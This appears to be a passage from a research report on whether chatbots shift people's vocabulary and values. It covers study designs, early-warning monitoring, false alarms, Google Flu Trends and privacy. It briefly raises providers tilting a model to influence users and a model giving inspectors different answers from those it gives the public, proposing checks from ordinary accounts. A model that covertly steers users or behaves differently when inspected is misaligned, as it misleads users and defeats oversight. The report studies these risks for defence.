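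The study identifies the effect of offering people a writing tool, and by the team's estimate the tool wrote more than half of the petitions from people who had it. Researchers could look for internalisation in what the same people later wrote without the tool, such as comments on other petitions. Change.org's own records may allow an even better comparison, because the company tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. The team had to leave out that period because it couldn't tell who had access.

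Employers can control which workers get access to a chatbot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports an experiment that gave Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings to some workers but not to similar colleagues. Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as the others, and somewhat faster. Researchers could use the same design to track wording, preferably in recorded meetings, where people are less likely to paste text from the assistant.

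A randomized trial of a workplace assistant could also measure how words spread between people if the employer varied the share of staff with access from office to office. Suppose a marker word occurs 14 times per million words among staff with the assistant, 12 among their colleagues without it, and 10 in offices where nobody has it. The difference between 12 and 10 is the spread to people without access, which a comparison within one office would miss. Staff without the assistant may still use ChatGPT, but random assignment should make such use about equally common across the offices at the start.

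### Following the same speakers

Neither staged access nor an outage shows what happens to a person's language over several years. For that, researchers would need a panel, a group of people whom they record repeatedly while also logging their chatbot use. A simple analysis would be

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_t + c\,x_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is how often person $i$ uses the marker words in year $t$, $a_i$ is that person's usual level, $b_t$ covers anything that affects everyone in that year, and $x_{i,t-1}$ is the person's chatbot use the year before. The coefficient $c$ shows whether people's speech changes more after years when they use chatbots more.

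The panel would compare each person with themselves over time, so new speakers can't produce the result. It would also show whether people keep a word after they stop using chatbots, and whether young people are changing because of chatbots or because they are young. It would not rule out every other explanation, because someone who moves from a building site to an office may start using ChatGPT and talking more formally in the same year. The term $b_t$ would absorb any influence that reaches users and non-users equally, so $c$ would understate the total effect.

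Such a panel couldn't rely on a single rare word. Recording each speaker for an hour a week would yield about 470,000 words a year, at roughly 9,000 words an hour. At the rate Anderson and colleagues found before ChatGPT, each speaker would say "delve" only once or twice in that year. Researchers would need to track long lists of words, or common choices such as whether people say "start" or "begin". To measure chatbot use, they could collect people's complete chat histories, as Karnam and colleagues did for 300 users, and learn which model each person used and which words it showed them.

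### Randomising harmless words

A chatbot provider could show most directly whether chatbots cause changes in their users' language. For a few months, its model would use "begin" more often than "start" with a random half of users and do the reverse with the other half. Researchers would then compare how often each group used the two words themselves. Outside trends could not explain a difference, because both groups would be exposed to them. Yakura and colleagues' picture game works this way over a single session. While people were still playing, they were 44 percentage points more likely to use a word if the chatbot had used it, and the effect was slightly smaller in the later test.

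A provider could detect far smaller effects. Suppose the share of occasions on which a person chooses "begin" varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point between the two halves, a trial would need

$$2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 20}{1}\right)^2 = 6{,}272$$

people in each half, and about 627,000 to detect a difference of a tenth of a point.

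Users' messages to the chatbot would be convenient to measure but poor evidence that they have internalised its words, because people adapt their language to whoever they are addressing and sometimes paste the chatbot's words back. Unaided speech with other people, recorded weeks later, would be much better evidence. If the provider assigned words by city instead of by person, researchers could also check whether people who never use the chatbot pick them up.

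The trial would try to change how people talk without their noticing, which raises the question of consent. Companies routinely test different wordings on their users, and saying "begin" harms nobody. But hardly any players in the picture game noticed the pattern, so users could not be expected to protect themselves by spotting it, and telling them the words in advance would spoil the result.

A reasonable compromise is to ask volunteers beforehand whether the chatbot may vary its wording for research on language, without saying which words, and to tell them everything at the end. Volunteers may differ from other users, which would limit how widely the result applies, but random assignment among them would still make the comparison fair. Recording volunteers' conversations with other people would require separate permission from everyone involved. Those other people might also pick up the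 words without having agreed to the experiment, which is another reason to choose words that carry no opinion, such as "begin" and "start" rather than "tax relief" and "tax cut". An independent board should approve the list, because a company that can move people from one harmless synonym to another could use the same method with words that do carry an opinion.

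## Whether monitoring could give early warning

Researchers have mostly measured the influence of chatbots after the fact. Regular monitoring might reveal a harmful change in time to stop it, but different harms would show up in different places.

One possible harm is that people's writing or opinions become so alike that good alternatives disappear. A model's values or factual errors could also spread to people who would otherwise have judged for themselves. People could become dependent on chatbots and cope badly with writing, decisions or loneliness without them. Finally, a provider could tilt its model's answers to influence users.

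To be useful, a warning of any of these harms must come before most of the harm occurs, and it must rarely be false, because people learn to ignore frequent false alarms. It must also be based on a measure with a known link to the harm, and someone must be able to act on it.

### From words to values

Words are easy to count, and they may spread the same way as beliefs and ways of thinking, which matter more. Yakura and colleagues write that shifts in spoken vocabulary "may offer an early indicator" of chatbots' effect on culture, and they ask what "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" might follow. Anderson and colleagues describe a "seep-in" effect, in which a person who encounters a word often enough starts using it without ever having preferred it. They worry that political or social beliefs could also seep in from a model that is badly aligned or built with bad intentions.

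On this view, a marker word is harmless in itself but shows where a model's prose has spread, like the dye plumbers use to trace a leak. If people in a town start using words a model uses unusually often, they have probably been reading or hearing its prose, but they haven't necessarily absorbed the opinions in it. A person who changes sides on immigration can lose friends, while saying "boast" instead of "have" carries no such risk.

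Yakura and colleagues' explanation of why words spread gives a reason to doubt that changes in vocabulary would give early warning of changes in convictions. They argue that people choose words automatically, with little of the caution they usually apply when learning from others. They also cite research showing that people distrust algorithms on matters close to their identity, though Yakura and colleagues expect this distrust to be weaker with chatbots. If words spread because of this lack of caution, convictions that people scrutinise should spread less easily.

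The experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla supports this doubt, since eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by only about one percentage point. In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, a single session produced a difference of 36 points in word choice. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the change in word choice would have been a poor predictor of the change in opinions.

The comparison is not quite a fair test of the seep-in argument, because the covert chatbot opposed views that people already held, while hardly anyone cares whether they say "mug" or "cup". Values might still seep in where people have no settled view, such as on whether someone who sends a machine-written condolence note should say so. But *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), which applies a theory of language evolution to chatbots, notes that "linguistic convergence alone cannot demonstrate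 convergence of thought", so researchers would have to measure those values directly.

The diversity of people's ideas is more closely tied to the harm. Qiu and colleagues call its loss an "early indicator" of lock-in, and in their simulations diversity fell before the group settled on one view. However, every simulated group ended up near an extreme, so the simulations can't show how often diversity falls and then recovers, which determines how many warnings would be false.

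A loss of variety isn't always harmful, either. Thejaswi and colleagues ask when shared AI assistance produces useful standardisation and when it removes too much diversity. They measure diversity by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of authors. If $P$ and $Q$ are the rates at which two authors choose each word or construction, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac12 \sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

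The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two authors' word choices is 0 if they make the same choices at the same rates and 1 if their choices never overlap. Suppose one author writes "begin" 90% of the time and "start" 10%, and another does the reverse. Their divergence is 0.53. If a chatbot brings them to 70/30 and 30/70, it falls to 0.12. By this measure, diversity has dropped by more than three-quarters, but readers have lost nothing of value. Statistics alone can't set the threshold for a warning, because somebody has to decide which differences are worth keeping.

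### "Delve" as a test case

The history of "delve" shows how much time a monitor might have gained.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | "Delve" appears in 2.3% of MDPI's articles, up from 0.5% in 2022 |
| September 2023 | Date of the strongest break in podcasters' use of ChatGPT's favourite words |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | "Delve" averages 44% above its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts |
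| March 2024 | Gray posts a preprint on chatbot words in scholarly papers, and people on social media start discussing "delve" |
| Mid-2024 | The gap between "delve" and its control peaks in podcasts |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | "Delve" averages 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts |

Yakura and colleagues' main analysis needs 18 months of data after ChatGPT's release. Monitoring based on it would have produced a result at the end of May 2024, two months after the public had noticed the word and shortly before its use in speech peaked.

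Monthly checks would have given an earlier warning. Before ChatGPT, the typical monthly gap between "delve" and its control was about 13%. If the monthly errors are independent, the typical error of a three-month average is 13/√3, or 7.5%. Suppose researchers had tracked 36 words typical of ChatGPT and raised an alarm whenever a word's three-month average was more than about 23% above its control, which is three times that error. The alarm for "delve" would have come in September 2023 if the gap grew in a straight line from ChatGPT's release to 44% at the beginning of March 2024, or in January 2024 if the growth started only in September 2023.

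The monitor would therefore have been about two to six months ahead of social media. Written archives would probably have shown the rise sooner because it was much larger there, but much of it came from pasted text.

An earlier warning about "delve" would have been correct, but the word did no known harm, and it is unclear what anyone would have done with the extra months. OpenAI could have trained its model to use the word less, but its later models use it less anyway. Speakers also stopped using it without being advised to.

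The example also makes the method look better than it is, because researchers now know which word to track. "Underscore" had the second-highest GPT score, and its use in podcasts clearly fell. Researchers who had tracked it instead would have concluded that people were moving away from ChatGPT's vocabulary.

### False alarms

A monitor that tests many words will find some changes by chance. Yakura and colleagues analysed 3,535 word stems in science and technology podcasts. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 177 false alarms (3,535 × 0.05) even if chatbots had no effect. Anderson and colleagues tested 107 words one by one without a correction for multiple testing, so chance alone would give about five significant results. They warn readers to expect some false positives, but argue that a strict correction would have hidden real changes.

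The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 3,535 stems, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000014. A placebo test with 100 comparison words can't produce a p-value below about 0.01, and about 35 of the 3,535 stems would reach that minimum by chance. To reach 0.000014, researchers would need about 70,700 comparison words, twenty times the number of stems in the analysis.

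Corrections of this kind don't remove real changes that have nothing to do with chatbots. When Yakura and colleagues searched for the clearest changes without considering which words ChatGPT prefers, the four words whose use fell most steeply were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". Podcasters really were talking less about Covid and more about AI.

Both problems are smaller if researchers use a new model's output to choose the words in advance. "Vaccine" would not be on the list, because the model doesn't add it to people's texts. With 36 words, the corrected threshold is 0.0014, and reaching it requires about 720 comparison words. Testing the group's average change is better still, because it is a single test. For Yakura and colleagues' 36 words, this test gave $p = 0.001$, with or without "delve".

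*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) takes this approach to students' reports. It identifies 17 verbs that were among the 50 most used by each of four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All 16 verbs it could compare with earlier reports had become more common, 10 of them significantly after a Bonferroni correction. "Enhance" rose from 14 occurrences to 122. If each verb had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of 16 rises would be 1 in 65,536. The students may have pasted the verbs from chatbot output, so the result is better evidence that the method works than that students have internalised the verbs.

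*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) extends the approach well beyond English. A model continues 100,000 text fragments, and a program compares its words with those in the human continuations. If $c_M$ and $c_H$ are a word's counts in the model's text and the human text, the published scores match

$$\ln\frac{c_M + 0.5}{c_H + 0.5}.$$

The added halves keep the score finite when people never use the word. "Emphasize", with counts of 5,180 and 16, scores 5.75. "Additionally", with counts of 421 and 0, has the highest score, 6.74. If people had used it twice, it would have scored 5.13, below "emphasize", so a monitor shouldn't rely on the exact ranking of words that are rare in human text.

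Profiles of new models can also reveal words that nobody is tracking yet. Geng and colleagues found that newer models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek's models, favour "via" and "beyond" in paper titles. Neither word significantly exceeded its projected frequency in real titles until 2025.

Even a single well-chosen measure will produce false alarms if researchers test it often enough. If they test it every quarter for ten years at the 5% significance level, they should expect about two. If one harmful change occurs in that decade and the test has an 80% chance of detecting it, only 0.8 of every 2.8 alarms, or 29%, will be real.

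Requiring a second positive result from a fresh sample in the next quarter would cut the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 (40 × 0.05²). It would also lower the chance of catching the real change from 80% to 64% and delay any alarm by three months. About 86% of alarms would then be real. These figures hold only if the errors in the two samples are independent. A new topic of conversation that distorted both samples would be as likely to cause a false positive in the second as in the first.

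### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how an attempt at early warning can go wrong. It used people's searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure from laboratory and clinic reports, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google hoped to provide it almost immediately.

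The engineers behind Google Flu Trends looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With more than 40,000 terms for every data point, some were bound to match by coincidence. Others matched because they were seasonal, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

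Google revised the system that year, but the errors continued. From late August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the 2011–2012 season they were more than 50% too high, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures.

A simple projection from the CDC's older figures would have had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information, but only as a supplement to the official count.

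Google kept changing its search engine, which was probably part of the trouble. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased flu-related searches by people who didn't have flu. Chatbot providers change their models too, and Lee warns that a list of marker words fixed in 2024 would undercount chatbot use in 2026.

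Errors in a language monitor would be harder to detect than errors in Google's flu estimates, which people could check against the CDC's patient counts. There is no equivalent count of people whose values a chatbot has changed, so a monitor that only counted words could be wrong for years without anyone finding out.

### A workable system

The monitor would therefore need a separate measure for each harm, as close to the harm as possible.

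| Harm | Most direct measure | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Differences between people's unaided speech or writing | Providers, by making answers more varied |
| Spread of values or errors | Surveys on questions where a new model differs from the public | Providers, teachers, public-information services |
| Dependence | How people cope during an outage or a trial period without chatbots | Providers, employers, doctors |
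| Deliberate influence | The model's answers to the same questions, asked from many ordinary accounts | Regulators, journalists |

Testing a model directly could reveal a deliberate slant before it had affected many people, so waiting for changes in human speech would be a mistake. Monitors would have to run the tests from ordinary accounts, because a provider could give inspectors different answers from those it gives the public.

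Speech samples would show how far chatbots' verbal habits had spread into people's unaided language. Researchers would keep the mix of ages, regions and occupations fixed and transcribe every recording with the same software. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 47% rise in a word as rare as "delve" takes at least 30 million words per period, or about 3,300 hours of speech. A thousand volunteers who each recorded an hour a week would supply that much in just over three weeks, although repeated uses by the same person would increase the sample size needed.

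The samples should also track features that people don't try to hide. Kosch and colleagues point out that recent conference papers use a wider vocabulary and denser word choice, and that these changes, unlike marker words, have not reversed as models have changed. But that evidence covers only a few years of papers, and speech may differ.

When a provider released a model, researchers would have it edit and continue a standard set of human texts, then record which words it overused. They would need to do this for several providers. Lee had models draft Korean abstracts of similar length and found the plain verb *salpyeoboda* ("examine") in 18% of those by Anthropic's Claude but 4% of those by OpenAI's model. The share in real abstracts from 2026 was 11%, so a forecast based on either model alone would have been misleading.

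A similar profile could cover values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends the World Values Survey for judging whether models reflect the values of different cultures. Since 1981, the survey has asked representative samples of people in more than a hundred countries about religion, family, politics and morality. Researchers could ask each new model the survey's questions and list those on which its answers differed most from those of a country's people. If people's answers later moved towards the model's more on the listed questions than on the others, that would be much better evidence than a rise in marker words that the model's values were spreading.

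The survey has completed only seven waves, about one every six years, so tracking the short list would take more frequent surveys. Detecting a shift of one percentage point on a question that divides people evenly would require surveying about 39,000 people in each of two rounds. Averaging over several questions could reduce that number.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, has already been surveying people around the world every two months about how they use AI and what they think of it. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 54% of respondents find AI companions acceptable for lonely people and 17% find AI romantic partners acceptable. Repeating those questions could show whether approval is growing. To show that a norm is changing, researchers would also have to ask people what they think others accept.

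Monitoring has to keep the same question wording and sample over time. In the index, 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month, whereas Pew Research Center's 2026 survey found that one in ten US adults used chatbots for this purpose. The two surveys covered different populations and probably asked different questions. Switching from Pew's survey to the index would show a nearly sevenfold rise even if usage hadn't changed.

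Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, includes polls from 2022 to 2025 by the research firm Ipsos. The polls ask about AI products and their effect on daily life, so they provide little evidence of how people expect to treat each other. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a long-term randomised trial on whether prolonged chatbot use changes how people see others. A trial like that could provide the missing evidence linking a measure to a harm.

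*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses mathematical models to explore how norms might change if people used AI often. The three Google DeepMind researchers propose such models as a quick first step before larger simulations. They highlight the risk of value lock-in when developers align a system to fixed values and don't update it as people's values change. Such models could help researchers decide which trends to watch most closely, but researchers can't use them to work out how large a change is dangerous until they have measured how strongly people respond to chatbots.

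None of these projects appears to combine speech samples, surveys and model profiles, or to have the job of issuing a warning.

### Who would run it

A national statistics office or a group of universities could run the monitor. Providers have the best data, and Qiu and colleagues consider them well placed to find out whether chatbots reduce diversity. But a provider can't credibly be the only one to check whether it is influencing its own users. An outside body would need early access to new models, a guaranteed budget and the right to publish results that embarrass a provider.

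The people running the monitoring would need to agree on alarm thresholds before seeing the data. A first alarm could trigger a new sample and a small experiment, and only a confirmed alarm would lead to a public warning or a request that the provider change its model. Because the evidence linking words to harm is so weak, a change in marker words alone should lead to further research at most.

Publishing the word list too early would spoil it. Speakers might avoid the words, as they seem to have done with "delve", and a provider could train its model to drop them without changing anything more important. The body could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, count the words, and then reveal them. The fingerprint is a short code that would later let others check that the list hadn't changed.

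The most serious objection is that a system for detecting influence over people's speech and opinions is a form of surveillance. Recordings capture family members and colleagues who never volunteered, and chat histories can contain medical and sexual details. The monitoring body could count words on the volunteer's own device and delete the audio, but everyone in the room would still have to consent to being recorded.

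Chat data held by providers needs a different safeguard. A provider could release only the number of users who typed a certain word, after adding random noise with a typical size of about 14. With a standard form of noise, including or leaving out any one user would change the chance of any published result by no more than about a tenth. The noise would barely affect a count of 5,000. Each further count about the same people would weaken their privacy, so the body would have to limit how many it requested.

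Word counts could also harm people who never took part in a study. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of models' verbal habits, concludes that studies of marker words can be used to track groups but not to judge who wrote a particular text. An employer or a teacher might still use a published list of these words to accuse someone of cheating. Yakura and colleagues note that people may come to associate such words with low skill, which is a particular risk for non-native speakers who use chatbots to write formal English.

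A government could abuse the survey part more easily. A ruling party would value records of which citizens were moving towards which opinions, and officials could dismiss an unwelcome shift in public opinion as the work of a foreign chatbot. The body should therefore keep names separate from answers, publish results only for large groups, and have no power to restrict what anyone says.
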